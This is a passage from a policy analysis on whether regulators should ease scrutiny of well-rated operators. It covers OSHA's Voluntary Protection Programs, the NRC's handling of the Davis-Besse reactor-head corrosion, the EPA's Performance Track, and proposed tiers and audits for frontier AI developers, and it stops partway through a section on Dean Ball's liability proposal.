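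The case can therefore take up to three months after the citations to reach the Assistant Secretary, who has no fixed deadline. The rules for inactive status don't put the site back on the programmed inspection lists, so the site apparently keeps its exemption throughout. OSHA could restore those inspections as soon as it makes a site inactive, without judging who was at fault. But programmed inspections are now so rare that this would be mostly symbolic unless OSHA scheduled one for the site.

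The table compares the current rules with those of 2013.

| | 2013 rules | 2026 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a site inactive | Ten days | 30 days |
| Death of a contractor's worker | Site becomes inactive | Region notifies headquarters, but the site need not become inactive |
| Work-related death of an employee | Notice of intent to terminate | Notice after citations, unless the region decides that the site should stay |
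| Willful violation without a death | Notice of intent to terminate | Meeting, then a decision by the region |
| Serious violation without a death | Region reviews the case | Region decides whether to act, and OSHA encourages a meeting |

The rule on contractors is a weakness. According to Barab, the 2013 policy made a site inactive whether the person who died worked for the site or for a contractor. The current manual requires inactive status after the death of a contractor's worker only if the event is also a catastrophe. Contractors often do a plant's most dangerous maintenance. Their workers were also the group for which the Department of Labor OIG could not confirm that OSHA had always followed up.

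A site can also lose its status for failing to report a death or serious injury on time. If OSHA issues citations for this, the same meeting and notice follow. The manual's other possible grounds for termination include falsifying data, obstructing OSHA, submitting self-evaluations late and losing union support.

Retaliation against a whistleblower is the only violation that automatically removes a site from VPP. Under some laws, the site is removed when OSHA makes a final finding against the employer. Under others, it is removed when the Labor Department's lawyers file suit, which can be before a court has ruled. If a willful violation kills someone, however, the site gets a meeting and a chance to persuade OSHA's regional office to let it stay.

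It makes sense to treat retaliation strictly, because VPP relies on workers to report hazards that inspectors won't be there to see, and a firm that punishes them for it undermines the program. Retaliation is also a manager's choice, whereas a death may be bad luck. But a willful violation involves a choice too, so this reasoning would justify automatic removal for both retaliation and willful violations.

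### It takes more work to remove a site than to keep it

A regional administrator who wants to keep a site in VPP after a death sends headquarters an email confirming that no further action is needed. Ending a site's participation against its wishes requires a memorandum of reasons, supporting documents and a briefing paper, and headquarters staff have to agree before the case goes to the Assistant Secretary. OSHA should be careful before it takes away a valuable status, but the extra work gives a busy region a reason to keep a doubtful site or encourage it to withdraw quietly.

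The administrator also has a conflict of interest. The manual makes regional administrators responsible for promoting VPP and for meeting headquarters' goals for it. Much the same conflict existed when the GAO did its audit. It would be safer to give the decision to an official with no responsibility for the program's growth.

Most sites that expect to lose their status have good reason to withdraw first. A terminated site must take down its plaque and can't reapply for three years. A site that withdraws to avoid termination can keep displaying its plaque and can reapply one year after OSHA closes the enforcement case. OSHA also removes the withdrawn site's application, evaluation reports and yearly self-evaluations from the public file. Both terminated and withdrawn sites go back on the programmed inspection lists.

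The difference in waiting times may not matter much after an employee's death, because the five-year bar on new applicants is longer than either wait. The bar also makes OSHA much stricter with applicants than with participants. If two similar refineries each have a work-related death, the one outside VPP can't join for five years, while the one inside may keep its status after a single meeting.

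Some difference is defensible, because OSHA has evaluated the participant's safety system and may know more about it. But a mistake about an exempt site could also last longer. One way to narrow the gap would be to require removal when serious or willful violations contributed to a work-related death. The region would keep its discretion over deaths where inspectors found nothing seriously wrong, since bad luck is most plausible in those cases.

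OSHA could also publish a short explanation each time it lets a site keep its status after a death. At the rate the Inspector General found, that would mean about seven explanations a year, or fewer if OSHA left out catastrophes in which nobody died.

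## Checking whether a top rating misses serious danger

After a worker's death, OSHA knows to look at a site again. But other dangers grow for years without hurting anyone, and the operator can keep its top rating the whole time. This happened at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, where workers found in March 2002 that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue to face the US nuclear power industry since Three Mile Island.

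### A hole through six inches of steel

The lid, or vessel head, was a steel cap 18 feet across and more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through it and held the control rods. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When this water leaks, it usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm. If it stays liquid, it can corrode up to four inches of carbon steel a year.

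At Davis-Besse, a nozzle had cracked along its length, and the leak went undetected for at least four years. Acid in the leaking water dissolved a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's head. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining wasn't designed to hold that pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, only the plant's emergency systems could have prevented a meltdown. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the head would have lasted another two to 13 months.

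Workers found the cavity partly by luck. They were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways, which the six inches of steel around it should have made impossible. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost its owner, FirstEnergy, about $640 million.

### Green until the end

Davis-Besse received only green ratings from the start of the ROP in April 2000 until the discovery. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, notes that its ratings were still all green in the quarter when it shut down, and that the NRC considered it the best performer in the Midwest. The NRC then moved it straight into its special process for troubled plants that are shut down, without using the graduated responses in the middle of the Action Matrix.

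One performance indicator did measure coolant leakage, and it stayed green for leakage up to half the plant's legal limit. The table compares that threshold with the plant's unidentified leakage, which is leakage the owner couldn't trace to a source.

| | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| Legal limit | 1.0 |
| Level at which the indicator turns white | Above 0.5 |
| Leakage from 1995 to mid-1998 | 0.06 or less |
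| Peak in 1998–99, mostly from a relief valve | 0.8 |
| Typical leakage after the owner repaired the valve in 1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Owner's later estimate for the nozzle beside the cavity | 0.025 |

The leak that caused the damage was one-twentieth the size needed to turn the indicator white. A lower threshold alone might not have helped, because plants can't measure such small leaks precisely, and their daily estimates are sometimes negative.

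But for more than two years after the 1999 repair, leakage stayed at least two and a half times as high as before, and nobody found out why. An indicator that compared the plant with its own past would have shown the increase. The cracked nozzle accounted for only a small part of it, so a search might have found other leaks first.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) notes that the indicator would have been white in 1999 if it had existed then. That would have brought a supplemental inspection, but the relief valve accounted for most of the leakage at the time, so the inspectors might well have looked no further.

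### Warnings that never became findings

The plant showed many other signs of trouble. Boric acid clogged the reactor building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning, and FirstEnergy cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors used to last a month, but at times workers had to change them daily. In 1999 the filters began to collect rust, and a laboratory concluded that it probably came from a very small steam leak.

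FirstEnergy mostly treated these problems as routine maintenance. It brought in portable air filters, moved the monitors' sampling points, and bypassed part of the monitoring equipment. During refuelling in April 2000, its staff recorded about 15 gallons of reddish-brown deposits that had come off the vessel head. They began cleaning the head, but managers stopped the work with acid still on it, partly to keep to the restart schedule. The company's auditors praised the cleaning without looking at the head.

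The senior NRC inspector at the plant knew about boric acid on the reactor vessel head. He told the task force that he hadn't thought it was significant and had trusted FirstEnergy to deal with it, so he didn't follow up or tell his supervisor.

The new rating system made the symptoms less visible. In 1999, five inspection reports in a row discussed the leakage or its effects. From April 2000, the NRC limited its reports to issues that were more than minor. Each symptom looked minor when an inspector considered it alone, and the subject disappeared from the reports.

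In February 2001 an NRC team checked how well the plant found and fixed its own problems, the first such inspection in about two and a half years. The team chose which problems to examine from a list of short summaries. It did not choose the vessel head problem, whose summary mentioned boric acid leaking from "weep holes" but not the amount or colour. The team concluded that the plant was handling its problems properly.

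The NRC's 2026 decisions make both weaknesses somewhat worse. The team inspection will now happen every three years, which is longer than the gap at Davis-Besse. The new screening test will also classify more problems as minor. The clogged monitors might still count as more than minor, because they stopped working, but a small unexplained leak probably wouldn't.

### How a good reputation reduced scrutiny

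Davis-Besse informally received earned relief that no rule had granted. The NRC regarded its operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, and the GAO found that this led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. The NRC's regional office was busy with plants that had known problems, and it had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse for most of the year ending in June 1998, or from September 1999 to May 2000. In 1999 it spent significantly fewer inspection hours there than at the region's other single-reactor plants.

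The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) says in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011) that fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which confirmed the plant's good reputation and justified even fewer inspections. This is plausible, but inspection hours were lowest in 1999, before the Reactor Oversight Process began. UCS also claims that the region had to give the plant good marks in 2001 because the region couldn't handle another problem plant. UCS offers no direct evidence for this, and the team's reliance on short summaries is a simpler explanation.

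The GAO wasn't certain that a fully staffed region would have followed up the signs, because a plant is so large that inspectors can miss important problems, and they have time to pursue only some of the owner's reports. The inspectors also didn't know what the signs meant. The regional inspector who covered the 2000 refuelling had never heard of the NRC's notices about boric acid corrosion. Staff at headquarters had written in 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode a vessel head, but they thought the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.

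Davis-Besse weakens the case for relying on a permanent minimum of inspection to correct a wrong rating, because the plant had resident inspectors throughout and they saw most of the evidence.

### The inspection that found it

An inspection unrelated to the plant's rating finally exposed the corrosion. In spring 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks are especially dangerous because they can make a nozzle break off. The NRC and the industry ranked similar reactors by how long and how hot they had run, and judged Davis-Besse highly susceptible to cracking. In August the NRC asked the owners of these reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

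FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. Its staff had estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail, and used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such a failure would damage the core. Together, these figures imply an increase of about 1 in 18,500 in the yearly risk of core damage. The NRC would have rated that increase yellow if it had graded it as a finding lasting a year. The estimate was too low because it left out corrosion.

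NRC officials believed they needed proof of a leak before they could order a shutdown, but they couldn't get proof without shutting the plant down. The agency's Inspector General concluded that the NRC had decided against ordering a shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. The NRC disputed this, and the GAO found no records that could settle it.

### What the NRC changed, and what it refused to change

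Senior managers generally agreed with the task force's 51 recommendations, with two exceptions (Paperiello, 2002, *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report*). The NRC required owners to examine vessel heads more thoroughly and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. It also told inspectors to review five years of a plant's problems for any that kept recurring. The GAO expected the extra work on vessel heads and recurring problems to take at least 200 hours per reactor a year. It thought that another badly corroded head was unlikely, but that a different hazard could go unnoticed in the same way.

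For this reason, the GAO wanted the NRC to assess each plant's safety culture, meaning how far its managers and staff put safety first. For about a decade, FirstEnergy had put off a modification at Davis-Besse that would have made the head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. The number of engineers had fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

The NRC refused to assess safety culture, on the grounds that doing so would draw it into managing the plants. In its formal reply, the NRC (2004) also complained that the GAO's draft lacked balance. The first objection is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own actions and with practice abroad. The NRC had made safety culture a condition of restarting Davis-Besse, and had required an outside assessment of it every year for five years. Regulators in Canada, Finland and several other countries already assessed it.

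The supplemental inspections that now cover safety culture start at Column 3, so Davis-Besse would not have received one.

### What later audits imply for comparing plants

According to UCS, the GAO reviewed the ROP again in 2006 and found that performance indicators were green more than 99 percent of the time. Almost all the differences between plants therefore come from inspection findings, which depend on the inspectors.

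A further GAO audit in 2013 found that the NRC's regions differed in how many findings they recorded. A plant with ten green findings may be no worse than one with five if its inspectors write up more of what they see. A plant in a stricter region will also sooner reach the 12 or 20 findings about human performance and problem-solving that the NRC counts as a "theme". Comparisons within a region are more reliable, though individual inspectors can differ too.

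Column placements appear to vary less across regions than findings do. Over the ROP's first ten years, each region had an average of five or six reactors outside Column 1. UCS suspects that the NRC was limiting the number of problem plants to what its inspectors could handle. It cites unnamed insiders, one of whom described managers downgrading a likely yellow finding to green because no inspectors were free. That could happen, but the averages are weak evidence for it. They amount to 19 to 25 percent of each region's reactors, about what one would expect if the regions had similar plants.

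The ROP does catch some declines early. UCS calls the case of Palo Verde, in Arizona, the ROP at its best. The plant's owner dismissed the first poor results as isolated events, but the NRC's extra inspections found more problems, and the plant's rating kept falling until the owner replaced its senior managers.

A long run in the top column is still a limited guide to future performance. Ten reactors spent all of the first 40 quarters in Column 1. Lochbaum (2015), in *Nuclear Safety Imperfection*, found that only three of them had kept a perfect record through 56 quarters.

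### Injury rates and exploding refineries

VPP has a similar problem at sites with major chemical hazards. OSHA admits a site partly on its injury rate, which mostly counts slips, strains and cuts. At a refinery with 1,000 workers, each recorded case adds 0.1 to the year's rate, whether it is a sprained back or a death. A corroded pressure vessel doesn't affect the rate until it bursts. A refinery can therefore improve its rate by preventing falls while the risk of an explosion grows.

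In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, examined BP's US refineries and reported in 2007 that the company had wrongly treated falling injury rates as a sign that it was controlling its major hazards. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. The two need different equipment, expertise and measures, so success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

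In 2007, OSHA began a national campaign of refinery inspections to look for weak process safety. The campaign excluded refineries in VPP because its inspections were programmed, and VPP sites are exempt from programmed inspections. Yet the VPP status that exempted these refineries depended partly on injury rates.

The exemption had some justification because VPP evaluations look at more than injuries. But a refinery with Elite status may now wait seven or eight years for its next evaluation, and damage like that at Davis-Besse could begin and become critical in that time.

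Counting later explosions would be a poor way to judge OSHA's decision. Suppose 20 VPP refineries each had a 1 percent chance of a major explosion every year. The chance of no explosions in five years would be 37 percent. If each refinery's annual risk were 2 percent, the chance would still be 13 percent. Five years without an explosion would therefore be weak evidence that the annual risk was 1 percent rather than 2 percent.

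### Checks that do not depend on the rating

The nozzle inspections of 2001 and 2002 are the best model for a regulator that gives relief to well-rated operators. The NRC chose reactors by their physical risk and exempted none for a good rating. OSHA could do the same by suspending the VPP exemption whenever it runs a campaign against a major hazard. In 2007, this would have sent inspectors into VPP refineries to check equipment whose condition injury rates don't measure. It would have added few inspections, because there are few refineries.

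Regulators can also measure precursors, the small failures that come before a large one. The NRC's task force proposed studying an indicator that would track the number, size and duration of known leaks a plant had not repaired. At Davis-Besse, even a count of cooler cleanings would have shown that something was wrong. For a refinery, useful measures would include overdue vessel inspections and small releases of flammable gas. Operators would report most of these figures themselves, so the regulator would need to check some of them against maintenance records.

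Random audits of top-rated operators would miss many individual cases. If the NRC thoroughly audited nine of its 90 Column 1 reactors each year, a reactor with a fault that took four years to become dangerous would have only about a one in three chance of being audited in time, so the audits would probably have missed Davis-Besse.

These audits are mainly useful for measuring how often the top rating is wrong. If 45 audits over five years found no serious hidden fault, the NRC could be fairly confident that fewer than about 6 percent of top-rated reactors had one, assuming the audits were good enough to find one. OSHA could measure this for VPP refineries by auditing a random sample without notice.

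A regulator can also compare its inspectors' judgments by sending a second team from another region to a site the first team has already judged. At Davis-Besse, a second team might have questioned the owner's belief that the boric acid came from leaking flanges above the vessel head, since a 1999 check had found no flange leaks. At a VPP refinery, OSHA could compare the evaluators' conclusions with those of enforcement inspectors who specialise in process safety.

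However, inspectors from one agency tend to share its blind spots. NRC officials told the GAO that the vessel head was "not on the radar screen". A French inspector would have been more likely to think of checking it, because France had found a cracked nozzle in 1991 and then required plants to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling.

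## Measuring whether the relief improves safety

A regulator could misjudge some operators and still make workplaces safer overall, if its scheme led enough operators to improve. OSHA's main evidence that VPP improves safety is that participants consistently report injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. Agency officials told the GAO that this was the best measure of the program's performance. But OSHA admits sites because their rates are low, so a gap would exist even if VPP had no effect.

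### How selection produces the gap

Suppose an industry has five plants of equal size, with steady rates of 0.8, 1.2, 2.0, 3.2 and 4.8 cases per 100 workers. Three plants are below the average of 2.4, so they pass VPP's injury test. If those three join and nothing changes at them, the members' average is 1.3, 44 percent below the industry's. These numbers are invented, but they show that selection alone could produce most of the gap OSHA reports.

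The test is not very selective either. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who study regulation, point out that about half the sites in an industry would pass if rates were spread evenly around the average. In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, they also report that four of OSHA's ten regions had accepted between 83 and 99 percent of applicants since 1982. This might only mean that weak sites rarely apply, since OSHA estimates that an application takes about 200 hours. But that self-selection would be another reason to expect low rates at VPP sites even if the program had no effect.

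The members' average injury rate also falls when a site with a high rate leaves, even though nobody is safer. By August 2015, 1,421 sites had left VPP, and OSHA had terminated only 31 of them. Many of the others had closed or finished a construction project, but some probably withdrew because their injury rates were rising.

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems but adds others. In an account of VPP's first 26 years, OSHA describes how MYR Group, which builds power lines, cut its total case rate from 7.3 in 2002 to 2.7 in 2007. But the company was also facing significant enforcement actions in 2002, so the threat of punishment may explain much of the drop. Its rate may also have fallen partly because injuries were falling across its industry.

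Selection can hide a real benefit as well as create a false one. If a plant spends two years fixing hazards to qualify for VPP, the program has made the plant safer before it joins. Comparing the plant's injury rates just before and just after admission would miss this improvement.

### Injuries missing from the logs

The rates are also unreliable. The GAO compared the rates sites had reported for 2003 to 2007 with the rates OSHA's teams noted on their visits. It had data for about 105 of the 184 sites in its sample, and the two figures disagreed at 35 percent of those. One site had reported a rate of zero for a period in which OSHA found 1.7. The GAO doesn't say how many of the reported rates were too low, so some of the errors may have made sites look worse than they were. But OSHA's own figures may have been too low, because its teams usually lacked approval to see workers' medical records.

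Some workers at VPP sites told the auditors that managers used the rate requirement to pressure them not to report injuries. The auditors couldn't tell from their interviews how common this was, but the requirement does create an incentive to underreport. Suppose a site has 250 workers in an industry whose average rate is 2.4. If it records 20 cases in three years, its rate is 2.7 and it fails the test. If three of those cases, one a year, go unrecorded, its rate is 2.3 and it passes.

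Firms outside VPP under-report too, so under-reporting exaggerates the gap in injury rates only if VPP sites leave out a larger share of their cases. The evidence OSHA relies on doesn't measure whether they do. VPP's injury-rate requirement gives sites an extra reason to under-report, but their training and yearly self-evaluations might make their records more accurate than average.

OSHA has since tightened its checks. According to the GAO's record of the agency's response, evaluation teams must now compare their on-site findings with the figures the participant reported, and the participant must correct any discrepancy. This should catch arithmetic errors and misclassified cases, but it won't catch injuries that workers were afraid to mention, because those appear in neither set of figures.

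### The Gallup study

OSHA once paid for an evaluation, which the GAO had recommended in 2004. The polling company Gallup sent a questionnaire to all 834 federal VPP sites and reported the results in September 2005. Only 46 percent of the sites responded, and 34 percent, or about 280, completed the questionnaire. Sites that were pleased with VPP may well have been more willing to answer.

Gallup didn't verify the answers or measure other things that could have changed a site's injury rate, such as new machinery. About two-thirds of its report concerned mentoring and outreach, which are poor measures of safety. The GAO concluded that the findings were neither reliable nor valid.

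Coglianese and Nash note that the study had no data on companies outside VPP. Even with a full response rate and accurate answers, it could not have shown what would have happened at the same sites without the program.

OSHA officials accepted these limitations but told the GAO that they had no plans for another evaluation, because participants' low rates already showed that VPP worked. That reasoning is circular, and more figures of this kind would have the same problem. OSHA still evaluates participants' rates every year, and its 2024 evaluation describes the self-evaluations that participants must carry out as part of the process. Coglianese and Nash, writing in about 2016, knew of no independent, systematic academic study of VPP, and they did not themselves compare members' injury rates with those of similar non-members.

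### The case for the program

A BIC Magazine column promoting VPP describes OSHA's cooperative programs as "proven to save lives" but cites no study. It also presents the fact that many sites have belonged for ten years or more as evidence of continuous improvement. Long membership suggests that employers find VPP worthwhile, but they might value the recognition more than any change in safety.

The participants' association and its allies have a better argument based on what VPP requires sites to do. Managers have to look for hazards, involve workers and open the plant to outsiders, which has probably prevented at least some injuries. Workers at one site told the GAO that VPP had led managers to address several safety problems they had been trying to get corrected for years. OSHA's deputy head testified that he had visited VPP plants across the country and found safety systems that were often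 more rigorous than the law required (ISHN, *Deputy assistant secretary testifies on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*).

This makes a benefit plausible at some sites. It doesn't show how large the benefit is or how many sites had good systems before they applied. It also doesn't support the inspection exemption in particular, because a site could do all of these things and still face programmed inspections.

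### What the deaths can show

Deaths are a useful check because employers can't easily leave them out of a log. But the earlier estimate of about one death a year per 100,000 VPP workers, compared with about four nationally, depends on some uncertain choices.

| Deaths counted | Workers assumed | Deaths per 100,000 workers a year |
|---|---|---|
| GAO's 32, January 2003 to August 2008 | Federal VPP sites | 1.1 |
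| GAO's 32, January 2003 to August 2008 | Federal and state-run VPP sites | 0.8 |
| Journalists' count of at least 80, 2000 to mid-2011 | Federal VPP sites | 1.4 |

The GAO probably counted deaths only at federal sites, which would make the middle row too low, but the audit doesn't say so explicitly. The two estimates for federal sites alone assume that federal and state-run sites are the same size on average. Even with the same underlying risk, the number of deaths could easily have been anywhere from about 22 to 45 by chance.

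Even the highest figure is well below the national one, which suggests that under-reporting doesn't explain all of VPP's low injury rates. But the national figure is a poor benchmark because VPP has a different mix of industries. By 2008, it included 157 postal facilities and nearly 300 chemical plants. A fair comparison would use each industry's death rate to calculate the deaths expected at its VPP sites, then compare the total with the actual number.

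The GAO's figures don't allow that calculation. Even if they did, and VPP sites still proved safer than similar workplaces, that wouldn't show that VPP made them safer.

### What Performance Track showed

The closest comparison is the National Environmental Performance Track, which the EPA modeled on VPP, launched in 2000 and closed in 2009. Members set goals for cutting pollution beyond what the law required. In return they got public recognition, fewer reporting duties and a low priority for routine inspections. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports on several years of research, partly funded by the EPA, into the program. The program admitted 783 facilities in total and had 547 when it closed.

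The EPA credited members with large improvements, including saving 2.87 billion gallons of water, but it could not tell how much of this they would have done anyway. Managers at member plants told researchers that joining had been easy because they already met most of the requirements.

Members also tended to look better than average, as VPP sites do. The EPA's Inspector General found in 2007 that 22 of 27 members released less toxic material than their sector's average. However, 13 of 35 had more compliance problems than average. Coglianese and Nash found that successful applicants had lower toxic releases than those who were rejected or withdrew, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they weighted the releases by risk. So the EPA may have picked the cleaner applicants, but the comparison provides little evidence about how members compared with plants that never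 applied.

Coglianese and Nash matched five member plants with five non-members in the same industries, with similar workforces and compliance records. Toxic releases had fallen at all five members and at four of the five non-members. The clearest differences came from interviews, in which managers at member plants wanted recognition and sought contact with regulators and neighbours, while managers at the other plants preferred to obey the rules quietly and focus on their business. The researchers described members as "extroverts" and found no evidence that members systematically outperformed similar plants.

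Five pairs are far too few to rule out a moderate effect on pollution. They are also a poor test of lighter inspection, because government inspectors had recently visited three of the five members and three of the five non-members, so the promised relief may have made little difference in practice. Still, the study suggests that regulators shouldn't treat an application as a sign of good performance. A firm's openness can help a regulator, but less open firms may be just as safe.

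Other research gives some reason to expect small effects. In *Motivating without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that studies which detect an effect from voluntary schemes generally find a small one, and that the most effective schemes seem to depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation. If that applies to VPP, exempting members from inspection could make the program less effective by weakening that threat.

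A small effect would also reach few workers, because VPP covered about 885,000 people in 2008, less than 1 percent of the private workforce. If their injury rate was half the national rate and VPP prevented one injury in ten, it prevented about 1,800 injuries a year, while 4 million occurred nationally.

Better rewards may not attract many more firms. Coglianese and Nash found that, across 29 of the EPA's voluntary schemes, those with larger rewards also had stricter entry rules, and stricter schemes had fewer members. Nearly 1,300 companies joined one scheme that asked only for a letter promising to cut toxic releases. About 50 joined Project XL, which could waive almost any environmental rule but required long negotiations.

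### Admitting sites by lottery

OSHA could learn much more about whether VPP reduces injuries by using a lottery to decide when sites join. After checking which applicants were eligible, it would admit half of them immediately and the other half two years later. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be similar at the start, and any lasting difference in injuries would probably be due to VPP. Applicants can already wait well over a year for an evaluation visit, so the extra delay would not be unreasonable.

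Any effect will be hard to detect because few sites join the program. OSHA approved only 26 new ones in fiscal 2025. The table assumes that each site has 250 workers and 1.2 recorded cases per 100 workers a year, or three cases per site, and that the study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A site-year is one site followed for one year.

| Reduction in injuries | Site-years needed in each group | Years of new admissions needed |
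|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 1 |
| 30% | 50 | 2 |
| 20% | 118 | 5 |
| 10% | About 500 | About 19 |

If VPP halved injuries, an admission lottery could show it quickly. A 10 percent reduction, which seems more plausible, would take about two decades to detect at the current rate of admissions. Both estimates are best cases, because injury rates at real sites differ by more than chance. Comparing each site with its own earlier record would help account for those differences.

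This lottery would measure the combined effect of the evaluation, the status and the exemption, but not the effect of the work sites do to qualify, because Star applicants must already have had their safety systems running for a year. To measure the effect of that work, OSHA could hold a lottery earlier in the process, among employers who ask for help building a safety system.

### Inspecting some members at random

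Testing the exemption itself would be easier, because OSHA already has about 1,000 federal sites in the program. It could choose 100 at random, give each an ordinary unannounced inspection, and follow all the sites for five years. With the same assumptions about size and injury rates, the test could detect a drop in injuries of about 8 percent at the inspected sites, close to the 9 percent drop that randomised studies of ordinary inspections found at more dangerous workplaces.

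The test would need about 2 percent of the programmed inspections OSHA plans for 2027. If injuries fell noticeably at the inspected sites, the exemption would be making member sites somewhat less safe. If they didn't, OSHA would have its first good evidence that it can safely exempt these sites. The inspections would also show how often VPP sites have unreported serious violations. Some employers might object that OSHA had promised them an exemption, but the promise rests on a directive, and OSHA could make a small chance of inspection a condition of membership.

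Either test would need an outcome that the sites don't report to OSHA themselves. Workers' compensation claims, which the California study of random inspections used, are the best candidate. Some workers may be afraid to file claims too, so researchers should also check hospital records where they can. They should keep counting sites after they leave VPP, or the worst results will drop out of the average. At refineries and chemical plants, they would also need to track precursors such as leaks.

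The study would first need an accurate list of members. In 2013 the Labor Department's Inspector General could establish only that VPP had between 1,743 and 1,859 participants, according to Coglianese and Nash.

### Finding out where the inspectors went

OSHA justifies the exemption partly by saying that it lets inspectors concentrate on more dangerous workplaces. To test this, the agency would have to record the hours its staff spend recruiting, evaluating and monitoring VPP sites, the inspections it skips because of the exemption, and what inspectors do with the time saved. The GAO thought the program's growth had the opposite effect, leaving fewer resources for making sure other workplaces followed the rules.

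If OSHA's regional staff spent a year on inspections instead of supporting VPP, they could prevent roughly 4,800 serious injuries. Coglianese and Nash cite a 2011 OSHA report that put these staff at the equivalent of about 48 full-time employees. At OSHA's 2025 rate of about six working days per inspection, 48 inspectors could carry out about 2,000 inspections a year. The estimate assumes that each inspection would prevent 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, as Johnson and colleagues estimated for dangerous workplaces.

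VPP had about 1,700 federal sites at the time, so to match the inspections it would have had to prevent nearly three serious injuries a year at each one. A site with 400 workers and half the national injury rate records about seven cases a year, including minor ones. VPP would therefore have had to prevent more than a quarter of all the injuries its members would otherwise have had.

This comparison is probably biased against VPP. Some of its staff may not have been able to work as inspectors, and some of the 2,000 extra inspections would have been at less dangerous workplaces, where each inspection would have prevented fewer injuries. But even if the inspections' true benefit was only a third of the estimate, VPP would have had to prevent about one serious injury per site every year to match it. OSHA could replace much of this guesswork by having its staff keep timesheets.

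## What AI laws and proposals offer well-rated developers

OSHA can exempt a good employer from routine inspections because it already conducts them. No US agency has a comparable programme for frontier AI developers. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, writes that federal law requires no oversight of frontier AI. Most American proposals therefore start by adding scrutiny, and few offer much relief from it.

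A good safety rating could benefit a developer in four ways. A regulator might inspect it less often or ask it for less information. The law might protect it from some lawsuits. Officials might let it release new models sooner. And customers, insurers and investors might trust it more.

### Tiers based on size

AI bills often sort developers into tiers. Unlike the columns of the NRC's Action Matrix, these tiers mostly depend on size or computing power, so a developer can't improve its position by being careful. The leading example is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below.

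| Tier | Which developers it covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the government |
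| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check developers' safety practices |

A very large developer with a perfect record has the same basic duties as one with a terrible record. It can leave the top tier only if its revenue or spending falls. Size is a reasonable basis for setting initial scrutiny, because the biggest developers can probably do the most damage, but sorting developers by size gives them no reason to become safer.

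Size is also an imperfect measure of danger. Daniel King, who supports the bill, points out that a company could miss the top tier because it had no revenue yet, even after spending well over $10 billion. If its revenue stayed below $50 million, it would miss the middle tier too and have to submit only the basic reports. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the bill will stop covering some of them.

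### What existing laws reward

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI safety: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The laws rely heavily on safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will assess and reduce the most serious risks from its models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that state laws make developers publish these frameworks but don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate. A state that doesn't judge whether a developer is safe has no rating to base relief on. Publication can still affect a developer's reputation, since anyone can compare the frameworks.

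Of the three, Illinois comes closest to creating a rating. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent audits as the main difference between Illinois's SB 315 and the laws in California and New York. Illinois will require these audits every year from 2028. A clean audit might reassure customers or insurers, but the yearly audit is a fixed minimum, much like the NRC's baseline inspection. For the audits to provide earned relief, a good result would have to bring a further benefit, such as a longer wait before the next audit.

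The European Union offers something closer to lighter inspection. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a developer can show compliance by following a code of practice. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission promised to focus on whether developers that sign the code follow it. It warned that other developers might get more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials would know less about how they were complying. The Commission can also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

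A developer gets this treatment by signing the code and following it, not by having a good safety record. The EPA's Performance Track suggests caution, because the firms that joined it were keen to work with regulators but not clearly cleaner than similar firms. Still, the Commission gives up less than OSHA does, since it can question and fine signatories just as it can other developers.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't release a company from any legal duty. A company that joins mainly stands to gain a better reputation.

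### Protection from lawsuits in return for audits

Policy researcher Dean Ball proposes the largest legal reward. Under his plan, set out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers would join voluntarily, and those that met the standards would get a certificate protecting them from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when other people misused their models.

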